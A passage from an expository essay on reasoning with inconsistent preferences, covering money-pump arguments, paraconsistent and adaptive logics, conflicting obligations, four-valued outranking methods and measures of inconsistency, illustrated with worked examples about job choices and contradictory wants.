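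Commitment doesn't always help either. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent that can't look ahead has no preference between A and B. It is equally likely to face a situation where choosing A makes it miss a better version of A and one where choosing B makes it miss a better version of B. If it chooses A with probability p, its chance of missing out is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is, so committing to A or to B doesn't reduce it.

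Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, defends gaps more generally. He proves that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid every foreseeable sure loss, even under uncertainty, by choosing among acceptable plans and never following one that was worse than another available plan. The proof requires that if a chain of "at least as good as" comparisons leads back to its starting option, none of those comparisons is a strict preference. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rationality requires only this consistency, not completeness or full transitivity. Preferences meet the condition exactly when they can be completed into a single ranking, so Maya's, which cannot, fail it.

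Critics also ask whether an agent that keeps refusing options in this way effectively ends up with complete preferences. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, we can predict that it will reach the hay, but it still doesn't prefer hay to water. He proves that if no new options appear, the agent's past choices never fill the gaps in its preferences.

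### When do people pay?

The remaining premise is that someone offers the swaps. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, searched for evidence that people with cyclic preferences become money pumps. They found 107 articles but no case of anyone being continually exploited in this way. Since few researchers had tried, the lack of cases is weak evidence of how easily it could happen.

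The evidence is better on reversals between choosing and pricing. Suppose someone prefers lottery ticket A to ticket B, but prices A at $3 and B at $5. A trader can sell her B for $5, swap it for A, and buy A back for $3, leaving her $2 poorer. Of 1,036 articles on such reversals, Arkes and colleagues found only four that tested whether the reversals cost people anything. In one, reversals made up 33% of participants' responses at first, but that rate halved after three rounds of exploitation and was below 5% after nine. In another, reversals in one group fell from 55 to 1 after three transactions. A third found no drop in the number of reversals, though the average cost of each fell by 39%.

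These losses were real, but most people soon stopped incurring them. The experiments recorded choices and prices, so they can't show whether people changed their preferences or just stopped acting on them.

Gustafsson argues that whether a person is rational shouldn't depend on the luck of whom she meets, so her preferences are irrational if they would force her to pay in even one possible situation. He doesn't claim that cyclic preferences are likely to do harm. Anyone who rejects his principle can conclude only that people with cyclic preferences lose by them in some environments. Even if the principle is right, the argument applies only to preferences that determine what a person does at each moment. If Maya's cyclic preferences are judgments about which job is better all things considered, the three-offer pump is a good reason to think that at least one of them is wrong. If she is only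 counting the criteria that favor each job, the pump is a reason not to swap every time the count favors the new one.

How risky that policy is depends on the setting. She would lose the most to a trader who knows her preferences, and economists have used the amount such a trader could extract, called the money pump index, to measure inconsistency. She could also lose money without a trader, by changing gyms every year and paying a joining fee each time. But if she chooses one of the jobs this week and stays in it, no one can exploit her preferences this way, and she still has to decide which job to take.

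## How can logic state contradictory preferences without everything following?

In classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics and of most textbooks, a contradiction implies every other statement. Logicians call this rule explosion, and the proof takes four lines:

1. Jacobs wants the painting. (premise)
2. Jacobs does not want the painting. (premise)
3. Jacobs wants the painting or the moon is square. (from 1, since an "or" statement is true if one side is)
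4. The moon is square. (from 2 and 3, since 2 rules out the first side)

William of Soissons found this argument in the twelfth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996), though philosophers now usually name it after C. I. Lewis. The last step, which rules out one side of an "or" and keeps the other, is called the disjunctive syllogism. A logic is paraconsistent if explosion fails in it.

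Wanting a painting in the office and wanting not to have one there, as Jacobs does, is not yet a contradiction of this form. The second want is a want for a bare wall, which differs from lacking a want for the painting. Jacobs connects the two by a rule called N: if a person prefers not-p to p, then that person does not prefer p to not-p. Write "Pref p" for "prefers p to not-p", and let p be having the painting and q be killing a puppy. Then:

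1. Pref p and Pref not-p (assumption)
2. Pref p (from 1)
3. Pref p or Pref q (from 2)
4. Pref not-p (from 1)
5. Not Pref p (from 4, by rule N)
6. Pref q (from 3 and 5, by disjunctive syllogism)

Since q could be anything, someone torn over one painting would prefer everything, including both killing the puppy and sparing it.

### Which step should go?

Refusing to split the assumption into lines 2 and 4 achieves little, because if Jacobs mentions the two wants on separate occasions, those lines are already premises.

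Refusing line 3 blocks the argument, but it also blocks harmless reasoning. Suppose anyone who wants a painting or a mirror needs a hook. If we knew that someone wants a painting, we could no longer use this rule to conclude that they need a hook, because we could not first conclude that they want a painting or a mirror.

Rule N is more disputable. Jacobs defends it by taking "I prefer X to Y" to mean that I would certainly choose X if I had to choose between them. Someone certain to choose the bare wall is not certain to choose the painting, so N holds. But nobody can be certain to choose both of two mutually exclusive options, so on this reading line 1 is never true. If preferring means feeling drawn to something, line 1 can be true, but then N fails, because feeling drawn to the bare wall doesn't stop Jacobs from feeling drawn to the painting too.

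N fits best if "Pref p" states what a person judges, that p is better than not-p. A person can judge that each of two things is better than the other, even though this cannot be true. Anyone who rejects N altogether must accept that "she'd rather have no painting" leaves open whether she'd rather have one.

Jacobs keeps N and gives up the disjunctive syllogism. This is a large loss, since people use the syllogism whenever they find an answer by elimination. Jacobs replies that it remains reliable wherever preferences are consistent and, borrowing from the philosopher Graham Priest, compares it to the rule that only part of a collection has fewer members than the whole, which fails only for infinite collections.

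The word "or" may also be ambiguous. Someone who says "she wants a painting or a mirror" usually means that if it isn't a painting, it's a mirror. Line 3 follows from the claim about the painting alone, so it gives no reason to believe the same about the puppy.

### Changing the truth values

Priest's Logic of Paradox (1979) makes it possible to keep lines 1 to 5 and reject only line 6. A statement can be true, false, or both. "Not", "and" and "or" work as follows:

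| Statement | True when | False when |
|---|---|---|
| not A | A is false | A is true |
| A and B | A is true and B is true | A is false or B is false |
| A or B | A is true or B is true | A is false and B is false |

These are the classical conditions, except that a statement can now meet those in both columns. A statement is "at least true" if its value is "true" or "both". An argument is valid if its conclusion is at least true whenever all its premises are.

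Now give "Jacobs wants the painting" the value both, and "Jacobs wants to kill a puppy" the value false:

| Statement | Value |
|---|---|
| Jacobs wants the painting | both |
| Jacobs does not want the painting | both |
| Jacobs wants the painting or wants to kill a puppy | both |
| Jacobs wants to kill a puppy | false |

The third statement is true because its first side is true, and also false because both of its sides are false. The second and third statements are the premises of the disjunctive syllogism. Both are at least true, but the conclusion is only false, so the inference fails. Explosion fails in the same way, with the first two statements as premises.

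The logic also loses an inference that is harder to do without. When "if A then B" means "not A or B", as in classical logic, B no longer follows from A and "if A then B". In the example, "If Jacobs wants the painting, Jacobs wants to kill a puppy" is at least true because "Jacobs does not want the painting" is at least true. Logicians who want this inference back have to add a different kind of "if", such as the one in relevant logics, which requires a connection in content between the two parts.

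Belnap–Dunn logic uses the same table but allows a fourth value, neither. Bílková, Frittella and colleagues (2024), in *Two-layered logics for probabilities and belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic*, explain the four values as what a source says about a statement: only that it is true, only that it is false, both, or nothing either way. In notes on Jacobs's office, the statement about the painting would have the value both, and a statement about a clock that nobody had asked about would have the value neither. The logic separates a conflict from a gap, which a bare record of choices cannot do. Because a statement can have the value neither, "Jacobs wants a clock or does not" is not guaranteed to be true.

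Priest thinks that some contradictions are true, a view called dialetheism. Using either logic doesn't require accepting this view, because the value "both" can simply mean that the notes contain evidence for a statement and evidence against it.

### Reasoning from the consistent parts

Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor (1970) kept the classical rules but applied them to only some of the premises at a time. They used maximal consistent subsets, which are consistent sets of premises that would become inconsistent if we added any of the premises left out. Suppose the notes on Jacobs contain three premises:

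- Jacobs wants the painting.
- Jacobs wants no painting.
- Jacobs wants a plant.

Given rule N, the first two premises conflict. There are two maximal consistent subsets, one with the painting and the plant and the other with the bare wall and the plant. We can then ask what follows from every subset, or what follows from at least one:

| Conclusion | From every subset | From some subset |
|---|---|---|
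| Jacobs wants a plant | yes | yes |
| Jacobs wants the painting | no | yes |
| Jacobs does not want the painting | no | yes |
| Jacobs wants the painting and does not want it | no | no |
| Jacobs wants to kill a puppy | no | no |

Rescher and Manor's rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, accepts whatever follows from some subset. This preserves both sides of the conflict, but we can't safely combine the conclusions. An assistant who acted on them one at a time might order a frame and then cancel it. Conclusions that follow from every subset are safe to combine, but they don't settle whether Jacobs wants the painting.

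The stricter rule can still use the disputed premises. Suppose that if Jacobs wants the painting, an old nail has to come out to make room for a stronger hook, and if Jacobs doesn't want it, the nail has to come out because it is ugly. Each subset then implies that the nail has to come out. This doesn't follow in the Logic of Paradox, because giving "Jacobs wants the painting" the value "both" makes the two "if" statements at least true whether or not the nail has to come out.

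A weakness of the method is that its results depend on how we divide the premises. If we treat "Jacobs wants the painting and a plant" as a single premise, one of the two subsets contains only the preference for a bare wall, so the plant no longer follows from both. If we treat "Jacobs wants the painting and wants no painting" as a single premise, that premise belongs to no consistent subset, so the method discards the conflict we wanted to describe.

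Ranking the premises can reduce the number of subsets. Roos (2024), in *A logic for reasoning with inconsistent knowledge*, restates a system from 1992 that goes through the premises from the most to the least reliable and keeps each one that is consistent with those already kept. Where the ranking leaves two premises unordered, the system tries every order and accepts only what follows each time. If Jacobs asked for a bare wall in a moment of irritation, we might rank that premise below the other and conclude that Jacobs wants the painting. But the ranking would then resolve the conflict, and a want isn't less reliable just because another want opposes it.

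### Classical rules until a contradiction appears

Most of what Jacobs wants is presumably consistent, so giving up elimination everywhere because of one painting seems wasteful. Adaptive logics, which the logician Diderik Batens pioneered, allow the classical rules except where a contradiction makes them unreliable.

Suppose the notes state that Jacobs wants a plant or a lamp, and does not want a lamp. In the Logic of Paradox we can't conclude that Jacobs wants a plant, but we can conclude that either Jacobs wants a plant or the notes are contradictory about the lamp. An adaptive logic treats the notes as consistent about the lamp unless they imply a contradiction about it, so it lets us conclude that Jacobs wants a plant. It doesn't let us conclude that Jacobs wants a puppy, because that inference requires the notes to be consistent about the painting, and they aren't.

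We may have to withdraw a conclusion even if nobody adds anything to the notes. We can adapt an abstract example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose the notes also state that Jacobs works late, that if Jacobs works late the office needs more light, and that if it needs more light Jacobs wants a lamp. A reader who has seen only the lines about the plant and the lamp will conclude that Jacobs wants a plant, but will have to withdraw that conclusion after working through the rest and finding that Jacobs both wants a lamp and doesn't.

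If the notes are consistent, an adaptive logic gives the same conclusions as classical logic. Such a logic seems the best fit for someone with a few conflicts among many ordinary preferences. However, a conclusion remains provisional until we know that no contradiction undermines it, and that can take a lot of checking in a long record.

### Conflicting obligations

Philosophers worked on a similar problem about obligations long before Jacobs wrote about paintings. Standard deontic logic, the usual logic of obligation and permission, has a rule matching N that if you ought to do something, it is false that you ought not to do it. Goble (2009) observes in *Normative Conflicts and The Logic of 'Ought'* that conflicts of obligation look commonplace, yet are impossible in this logic.

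Bernard Williams, in *Problems of the Self*, reconstructs the reasoning that seems to rule them out:

1. I ought to do a.
2. I ought to do b.
3. I cannot do both.
4. So I ought to do both a and b. (from 1 and 2)
5. But it is not the case that I ought to do both. (from 3, since "ought" implies "can")

Williams rejects line 4, which depends on a principle he calls agglomeration. The principle clearly fails for wants. Tom may want to marry Susan and also want to marry Joan without wanting to marry both. Williams thinks a person in a moral conflict similarly believes that he ought to do each thing, but not that he ought to do both.

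He also argues that moral conflicts resemble conflicts of desire more than conflicts of belief. Discovering that two of my beliefs can't both be true tends to weaken at least one of them, but discovering that I can't satisfy both of two desires doesn't in itself weaken either, and the one I don't act on may return as regret. Agamemnon, who killed his daughter so that his fleet could sail to Troy, might lie awake afterwards without doubting that he had chosen the better course. If we had to delete one of his obligations to keep the logic consistent, we would leave out what he regrets.

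Ruth Barcan Marcus defended the possibility of moral dilemmas by changing the test for consistency. On her account, a set of rules is consistent if people can obey all of them together in some possible situation. Greenspan (1983) describes Marcus's view using a doctor with two patients who need him equally. He ought to save each and can't save both, but his rules are consistent because he could have obeyed them all if the patients had fallen ill at different times.

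Jacobs's wants fail this test, because no office could both have the painting and not have it. Williams also set aside principles that contradict each other in every possible world, and doubted that they raised any interesting questions of their own. Their defenses of moral conflict therefore apply better to the doctor than to Jacobs.

However, work on obligations shows that rejecting rule N isn't enough to prevent explosion. Suppose we reject N but accept agglomeration for wants and inheritance, the principle that anyone who wants something wants whatever it implies. Agglomeration combines Jacobs's two wants into a want for a wall that both has a painting and doesn't. In classical logic, this contradiction implies everything, so by inheritance Jacobs wants to kill a puppy.

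Giving up agglomeration, as Williams does, blocks this argument but also blocks reasoning we need. Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, uses an example from the philosopher John Horty. Smith ought to fight in the army or do alternative service, and as a pacifist he ought not to fight. He should conclude that he ought to do the service, but he can't do so without combining his two obligations. Beirlaen suggests allowing people to combine obligations whenever they could fulfil both, as Smith could.

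If we apply Beirlaen's rule to wants and keep inheritance, it gives the right answer about Smith but the wrong one about Jacobs. Jacobs wants the painting, so by inheritance Jacobs wants the painting or a dead puppy. Jacobs also wants no painting. A bare wall and a dead puppy would satisfy both wants, so the rule lets us combine them and infer, by a form of disjunctive syllogism, that Jacobs wants a dead puppy.

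Goble instead restricts inheritance. In his logics, an obligation extends to its logical consequences only if the person has no obligation to do the opposite. Applied to wants, this blocks the first step of the last argument. Because Jacobs also wants no painting, wanting the painting doesn't imply wanting the painting or a dead puppy.

In *Tolerating Deontic Conflicts by Adaptively Restricting Inheritance*, Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus (2012) object that Goble's logics are too weak unless users state, case by case, which obligations are free of conflict. Smith, for example, would have to add that nothing forbids what his two obligations jointly require. If a user wrongly declares an obligation free of conflict, the declaration contradicts the other premises and everything follows again.

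Their own adaptive version treats obligations as compatible unless the premises imply a conflict, so Smith can conclude without extra premises that he ought to do the service. When no obligations conflict, it gives exactly the conclusions of standard deontic logic. Meheus, Beirlaen and Van De Putte treat agglomeration in the same way, allowing it as far as the conflicts permit. These results answer much of the complaint that tolerant logics are too weak, because the weakness now mostly affects conflicting obligations.

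### Does it help to state the contradiction?

None of these logics determines whether Jacobs should hang the painting. Matchett (2011), in *Ethics, Logical Consistency, and Practical Deliberation*, argues that even the most sophisticated deontic logic will overlook much of everyday reasoning about what to do. That seems right, but classical logic doesn't settle the matter either. It supports hanging the painting and leaving the wall bare equally unless someone first deletes one of the wants, and it doesn't determine which one to delete. With a tolerant logic, an adviser can at least buy the plant and leave the puppy alone while Jacobs thinks about the wall.

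A reader raised a more basic objection with Jacobs, that a fuller description of the wants would remove the contradiction. Williams accepts this for most conflicts of desire. A thirsty, lazy man whose drinks are across the room may say that he wants both to get up and to stay in his chair. But he actually wants a drink and a rest, and he could have both if someone brought him the drink.

Wanting and not wanting the same object is harder to redescribe. Williams notes that we can often still imagine the object without the features that put the person off, which would leave nothing to object to. But if the same features both attract and repel the person, removing them would also remove the attraction. Williams treats this kind of ambivalence as the limiting case, and Jacobs's two wants may be an example.

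Even when a better description exists, the person keeping the record may not have it. Given rule N, notes that contain "wants the painting" and "wants no painting" are contradictory until somebody finds out what Jacobs meant, and in a large collection the contradiction may go unnoticed. Computer scientists have looked for ways to remove contradictions from databases, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that these techniques can't guarantee a consistent result, because no general procedure detects every logical falsehood. A paraconsistent logic prevents any remaining contradictions from producing spurious answers.

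## How can one comparison record reasons for and reasons against?

Maya prefers job A to job B because A is better on pay and free time. Her preference doesn't show that A scores 2 out of 10 for interest and B scores 9. A logic that tolerates contradictions can't help, because nobody has recorded this reason against A.

In 1968 the French operations researcher Bernard Roy proposed a rule that treats strong objections separately from ordinary disadvantages. Under this rule, option x is at least as good as option y if two conditions hold:

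- Concordance: the criteria on which x does at least as well as y carry enough of the total weight.
- No veto: x doesn't trail y by more than a fixed amount on any criterion.

Option x outranks option y if concordance holds and no criterion vetoes the claim. Write w_j for the weight of criterion j and g_j(x) for the score of x on it. Concordance requires the criteria with g_j(x) ≥ g_j(y) to have at least a share γ of the total weight. Criterion j vetoes the claim if g_j(y) − g_j(x) > v_j, where v_j is its veto threshold. The weights only determine which groups of criteria are enough for concordance. If three criteria have weights of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.2 and γ is 0.7, the only groups that are enough are the first two criteria and all three. If γ is 0.6, the first and third are also enough.

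A veto can block a claim but never establish one. Tsoukiàs, Perny and Vincke, in *From Concordance / Discordance to the Modelling of Positive and Negative Reasons*, compare this power to the veto in the United Nations Security Council. They also describe a faculty choosing between two applicants for a management course. One has better grades in general but a very bad grade in management science, where the other is excellent. Some of the faculty won't call either applicant better, or call them equal, because the two are so different.

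### Three ways to fail

Tsoukiàs and colleagues point out a defect in Roy's rule. A claim can have support or not, and can face a veto or not, which makes four situations, but the rule gives only two answers. The answer is "yes" if the claim has support and faces no veto, and "no" in the other three situations.

Öztürk and Tsoukiàs, in *Modelling uncertain positive and negative reasons in decision aiding*, show why the difference matters. A parliament of 100 members passes a bill on an ethical issue only if at least 51 vote for it and no more than a third vote against it. Consider four possible votes:

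| For | Against | Enough support? | Too much opposition? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 20 | yes | no | true |
| 48 | 40 | no | yes | false |
| 60 | 40 | yes | yes | both |
| 41 | 25 | no | no | neither |

Only the first bill passes. The sponsors of the third should negotiate with its opponents, while the sponsors of the fourth should try to persuade the 34 members who didn't vote.

The last column uses the four values of Belnap–Dunn logic, which preserve all four situations when applied to "x is at least as good as y". The values have two orderings. In the truth ordering, "true" is highest and "false" is lowest, with "both" and "neither" in between and unranked against each other. In the information ordering, "both" is highest and "neither" is lowest, with "true" and "false" in between. A single scale from false to true would have to put "both" and "neither" somewhere in the middle,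 although "both" results from too much information and "neither" from too little.

Doherty, Driankov and Tsoukiàs developed an extended version, called DDT logic, for reasoning about preferences with these values. Tsoukiàs explains in *A first order, four-valued, weakly paraconsistent logic* that it distinguishes the negation of a statement from its complement. Negation swaps the reasons for and against, so a statement with the value "both" keeps that value. The complement reverses whether each kind of reason is present, so "both" becomes "neither".

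DDT logic also has statements about the reasons themselves, such as "there is support for A over B". These are either true or false, so all the classical rules apply to them, including the reasoning by elimination that Jacobs had to give up. Explosion also applies, but it does no harm because a record can't both contain a reason and lack it.

### Ten relations between two options

A full comparison of x and y needs two truth values, one for "x is at least as good as y" and one for "y is at least as good as x". *A new axiomatic foundation of the partial comparability theory*, by Tsoukiàs and Vincke, proves that a logic with n truth values allows at most n(n + 1)/2 different relations between two options, if the relation depends only on these two values. There are n² ways to assign the values. In n of them, both statements have the same value. The rest form pairs that differ only in which option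 comes first, so each pair counts as one relation. The total is therefore n + (n² − n)/2 = n(n + 1)/2.

With two values there are three relations: strict preference, indifference and incomparability. With four there are ten:

| x at least as good as y | y at least as good as x | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| true | false | strict preference |
| true | neither | semi-preference |
| both | false | weak preference |
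| both | neither | semi-weak preference |
| true | true | indifference |
| true | both | semi-indifference |
| both | both | weak indifference |
| false | false | incomparability |
| false | neither | semi-incomparability |
| neither | neither | weak incomparability |

The names are awkward, and other authors assign some of them differently, but the distinctions separate Jacobs, who is torn over the painting, from someone who doesn't mind either way. The person who doesn't mind has the value "true" in each direction. Jacobs has the value "both" in each direction, because there are reasons for and against ranking the painting at least as high as the bare wall, and reasons for and against ranking the wall at least as high as the painting.

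Tsoukiàs and Vincke tried the scheme on five examiners who had each partly ranked five candidates. They counted a claim as supported if at least three examiners agreed with it, and as opposed if at least two strictly preferred the other candidate. Roy's rule, which allows only two answers, made eight of the ten pairs incomparable. With four values, those eight pairs fell into five relations. One pair was "false" in both directions, which Tsoukiàs and Vincke describe as strong conflict, and another was "neither" in both, which they describe as complete ignorance.

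### Where Maya's conflict lies

Give Maya's three criteria equal weight, require support from two of them, and let a criterion veto a claim if the job trails by more than 5 points. The results are:

| Claim | Criteria in favor | Largest shortfall | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at least as good as B | pay, free time | 7 (interest) | both |
| B at least as good as A | interest | 3 (pay) | neither |
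| B at least as good as C | pay, interest | 4 (free time) | true |
| C at least as good as B | free time | 3 (interest) | neither |
| C at least as good as A | interest, free time | 4 (pay) | true |
| A at least as good as C | pay | 4 (interest) | neither |
| A, B or C at least as good as D | all three | none | true |
| D at least as good as A, B or C | none | 8 | false |

Jobs A, B and C are all strictly preferred to D. There is a semi-preference for B over C and for C over A. There is only a semi-weak preference for A over B, because interest vetoes the claim supported by two other criteria.

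Maya's original cycle didn't show which of its three preferences to question. The conflict is now in one pair, so someone helping her could ask whether she would really accept a job that scores 2 for interest, rather than asking her to reconsider everything.

Roy's original rule also breaks the cycle, but its result doesn't show why. It ranks B over C and C over A, and leaves A and B incomparable. The rule rejects both "A is at least as good as B" and "B is at least as good as A", so rejecting the first doesn't imply that B is better. In *On a bipolar foundation of the outranking concept*, Bisdorff (2010) treats this as a flaw and extends the veto principle to remove it.

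Where the conflict appears depends on the veto threshold, which Maya never stated. Thresholds of 4, 5 and 6 points all give the results above. At 7, no criterion vetoes any part of the cycle, so the cycle returns without any recorded opposition. At 3, each of the cycle's three preferences is vetoed by at least one criterion. Before drawing any conclusion from the veto, an adviser should ask Maya how large a shortfall she could accept.

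"C is at least as good as B" has the value "neither" because only one criterion supports it and no criterion counts strongly against it. Tsoukiàs and Vincke associate this value with missing information, but we know all of Maya's scores, and more information about the jobs might not change the value.

### Degrees of support and opposition

A fixed threshold also creates sudden jumps. A shortfall of 5 points has no effect on Maya's comparisons, but a shortfall of 5.1 would produce a full veto. Fuzzy preference relations avoid these jumps by giving "x is at least as good as y" a degree between 0 and 1.

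Roy's later method, ELECTRE III, calculates a degree of support c and a degree of opposition d, and combines them into a single number, c(1 − d). Full support with opposition of 0.5 gives 0.5, and so does support of 0.5 with no opposition. Full support with full opposition gives 0, as does no support with no opposition. Anyone who sees only the final number can't tell a conflict from a lack of reasons. Tsoukiàs and Vincke rejected fuzzy logic as a basis for their theory on these grounds.

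Perny and Tsoukiàs, in *On the continuous extension of a four valued logic for preference modelling*, use degrees but keep the two numbers separate. If p is the strength of support for a statement and n the strength of opposition, the statement has each of the four values to some degree:

- true: min(p, 1 − n)
- both: max(p + n − 1, 0)
- neither: max(1 − p − n, 0)
- false: min(1 − p, n)

The four degrees always add up to 1, and a statement is never partly "both" and partly "neither". Suppose support for "A is at least as good as B" is 2/3, the share of Maya's criteria that favor A, and opposition rises steadily from 0 at a shortfall of 4 points to 1 at a shortfall of 8. The shortfall of 7 then gives opposition of 3/4, so the statement is "true" to degree 1/4, "both" to degree 5/12, and "false" to degree 1/3.

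Perny and Tsoukiàs give an example with 100 voters, who play the same role as criteria. Forty-six voters rank four options in the order a, b, c, d, and the other 54 are divided among the three rotations of that order, such as b, c, d, a. Majorities prefer a to b, b to c, c to d and d to a, which is a cycle. Each voter's opposition to a preference counts for more if the two options are further apart in that voter's ranking. The first three preferences are then true to degrees of at least 0.73, but "d is preferred to a" is false to degree 0.8 and both true and false to degree 0.2. This is because only 54 voters prefer d to a, and the other 46 all rank a first and d last. As in Maya's case, measuring the opposition singles out one preference in the cycle.

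Fortemps and Słowiński, in *A Graded Quadrivalent Logic for Ordinal Preference Modelling*, object that adding p and n treats them as measured quantities, when people can often say only that one argument is stronger than another. Their version uses only minimums and maximums, so "both" becomes min(p, n) and "neither" becomes min(1 − p, 1 − n). Öztürk and Tsoukiàs reply that the four degrees then need not add up to 1, and that there can seem to be too much and too little information about a statement at once. "A is at least as good as B" would be "both" to degree 2/3 and "neither" to degree 1/4. Which version to use seems to depend on where the numbers come from. Adding is reasonable when p and n are shares of criteria, but probably not when they are someone's impressions of how strong the arguments are.

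Probability is a poor substitute for either version. Öztürk and Tsoukiàs note that if p is the probability that a statement is true, then n must be 1 − p. The degrees of "both" and "neither" are then always 0, so a probability of one half could describe someone with strong reasons on each side or someone with no reasons.

### Several points of view

A person may also be unsure how much each criterion matters. *Representation of preferences for multiple criteria decision aiding* (Greco and Słowiński, 2024) gives the example of a dean who compares students from three perspectives. The dean weights four subjects equally in the first, favors the sciences strongly in the second, and favors them slightly in the third. Within each perspective, the dean lets every weight vary by up to 15%. A claim that one student is at least as good as another is true if it holds for all these weights, false if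 it holds for none, and unknown otherwise.

Across the three perspectives, any non-empty combination of these three answers can occur, which makes 2³ − 1 = 7 overall values:

| Answers found | Overall value |
|---|---|
| true | true |
| true, unknown | sometimes true |
| unknown | unknown |
| true, false | contradictory |
| true, false, unknown | fully contradictory |
| false, unknown | sometimes false |
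| false | false |

One student has 80 in mathematics, 90 in physics, 50 in literature and 70 in philosophy. Another has 70, 80, 80 and 70 in the same subjects. The second student leads 75 to 72.5 when the subjects have equal weight, but the first leads 80 to 75 when the sciences are strongly favored. They tie at 75 in the third perspective, where small changes in the weights can put either ahead. The claim that the second student is at least as good as the first is therefore fully contradictory. The dean can trace this to literature, where the second student's large lead matters only if the subject has enough weight.

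Greco and Słowiński show that the seven values reduce to four if we merge "sometimes true" with "true", "sometimes false" with "false", and the two kinds of contradiction with each other.

### From comparisons to a choice

None of this determines which job Maya should take. Outranking needn't be complete or transitive, so these methods require a further step, called exploitation, to turn the comparisons into a ranking. Tsoukiàs and colleagues describe three procedures:

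1. Give an option one point for every claim in its favor that has support and one for every veto against a rival's claim. Subtract one for every supported claim by a rival and one for every veto against its own claims. Rank the options by their totals.
2. Count the points gained and lost separately. Rank the options once by most points gained and once by fewest lost, and keep only what the two rankings agree on.
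3. Put x above y only if "x is at least as good as y" has support and the reverse faces a veto. Then add whatever follows by transitivity.

The first procedure gives job B 3 points, C 2, A 1 and D −6. The second ranks the jobs in the same order. The third ranks A, B and C above D but not against each other.

B wins under the first procedure because the conflict between A and B cancels out. From the claim that A is at least as good as B, A gains one point for the support and loses one for the veto, while B loses one for the support and gains one for the veto. Maya's preference for A over B therefore doesn't affect the totals. The remaining comparisons favor B over C and C over A. The totals would be the same if the pair A and B had the value "neither" in both directions, so the final ranking loses the distinction between conflict and "neither" that the four values were meant to preserve.

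Greco and Słowiński's scoring has the same effect, because it counts the unknown value and both contradictory values as zero. Fortemps and Słowiński distinguish ignorance from contradiction, but only to break ties. They first rank options by how far the claims for them are true and the claims against them are false. If two options tie, the person can prefer the one with less contradiction or the one with less ignorance, depending on temperament.

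Tsoukiàs and colleagues acknowledge that nothing determines which procedure belongs with which version of outranking, and they accept any combination that suits the decision and the person making it. Small changes can also affect the result. When Greco and Słowiński applied an outranking rule to the dean's five students, the ranking was 4, 5, 1, 2, 3. At first, a comparison counted as settled within a perspective only if it held for all the sampled weights. When they lowered that requirement to at least 85% of the weights, the ranking became 4, 1, 5, 3, 2. Student 4 came first both times, so the dean could award a single prize with some confidence, but the order of the other students depended on a cutoff that the dean had to choose.

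## How can the amount of inconsistency be measured?

Someone with one cycle among a thousand preferences seems less inconsistent than someone who reverses every second answer, but no single ranking fits either of them. An inconsistency measure distinguishes such people by assigning a number to a set of statements or choices, which is zero if the set is consistent. Logicians have developed these measures mainly for lists of statements, which can include a person's goals, and economists have developed them for records of what people buy.

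### Conflicts in a list of goals

Suppose Jacobs lists five goals for the office:

1. a painting on the wall
2. no painting on the wall
3. a painting or a lamp
4. no lamp
5. a plant

No office could meet all five goals. The crudest measure gives every inconsistent list a 1 and every consistent list a 0. A finer one counts minimal inconsistent subsets, which are sets of goals that conflict together but stop conflicting if we remove any one of them. Jacobs's list contains two. Goals 1 and 2 conflict directly, and goals 2, 3 and 4 conflict because an office can't have a painting or a lamp while having neither. The whole list isn't a minimal inconsistent subset, because the other goals would still conflict if we removed the plant.

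Hunter and Konieczny (2008), in *Measuring Inconsistency through Minimal Inconsistent Sets*, also measure how much each statement contributes. Counting the subsets that a goal belongs to would give goals 1 and 3 the same score, although goal 1 is half of a conflict and goal 3 is only a third of one. Hunter and Konieczny instead split the blame for each subset equally among its members. If |M| is the number of goals in a minimal inconsistent subset M, the value of a goal is the sum of 1/|M| over all the subsets that contain it:

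| Goal | Share of first conflict | Share of second conflict | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| painting | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| no painting | 1/2 | 1/3 | 5/6 |
| painting or lamp | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| no lamp | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| plant | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The values add up to 2, the number of conflicts.

This equal split is an example of the Shapley value, a 1953 rule for dividing a team's earnings among its members. The rule gives each member the amount the team gains when they join, averaged over all possible joining orders. Here we add the goals to the list one at a time and assign each goal the conflicts that appear when we add it. A conflict among three goals appears only when we add the last of them. Each goal is equally likely to be last, so we assign each a third of the conflict.

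A simpler rule is to remove one goal at a time and measure how far the inconsistency falls. In *On the Measure of Conflicts*, Hunter and Konieczny (2010) show a problem with combining this rule with the crude 0-or-1 measure. In Jacobs's list, only removing "no painting" makes the rest consistent, so the rule would assign all the blame to that goal and none to the painting.

Hunter and Konieczny prove that their value is the only one that meets five conditions:

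- The values add up to the inconsistency of the whole list.
- Two goals have the same value if they would add the same amount of inconsistency to any set containing neither.
- A goal that belongs to no conflict has a value of 0.
- If two lists have no conflicts in common and combining them creates no new ones, each goal's value in the combined list is the sum of its values in the two lists.
- Every minimal inconsistent subset counts as one unit of inconsistency.

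The fourth condition lets us consider each conflict separately. For each conflict, one unit of blame must then be divided equally among its goals, with none assigned to goals outside it.

The same method works for Maya's six comparisons: A over B, B over C, C over A, and each of these jobs over D. We hold two rules fixed: preferences are transitive, and preferring A to B excludes preferring B to A (asymmetry). The cycle is then the only minimal inconsistent subset. Each of its three comparisons has a value of 1/3, and the three comparisons with D have a value of 0. If we add the two rules to the list, the subset has five members, each with a value of 1/5. Anyone who thinks, like Nurmi, that Maya's cycle is reasonable might prefer this version, because it includes transitivity among the things she could give up.

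Either way, the value doesn't single out the preference for A over B, unlike the four-valued comparison, which used Maya's scores for the jobs. The value depends only on which job she prefers in each pair.

### Counting subjects instead of statements

The number of conflicts and each goal's share of them depend on how a person divides up their goals. If Jacobs combines "no painting" and "no lamp" into one goal, both conflicts become pairs of goals, and the combined goal has a value of 1. Hunter and Konieczny think this dependence is sometimes right. A user who gives the designers of a computer system two separate requirements tells them something different from a user who gives one requirement with two parts.

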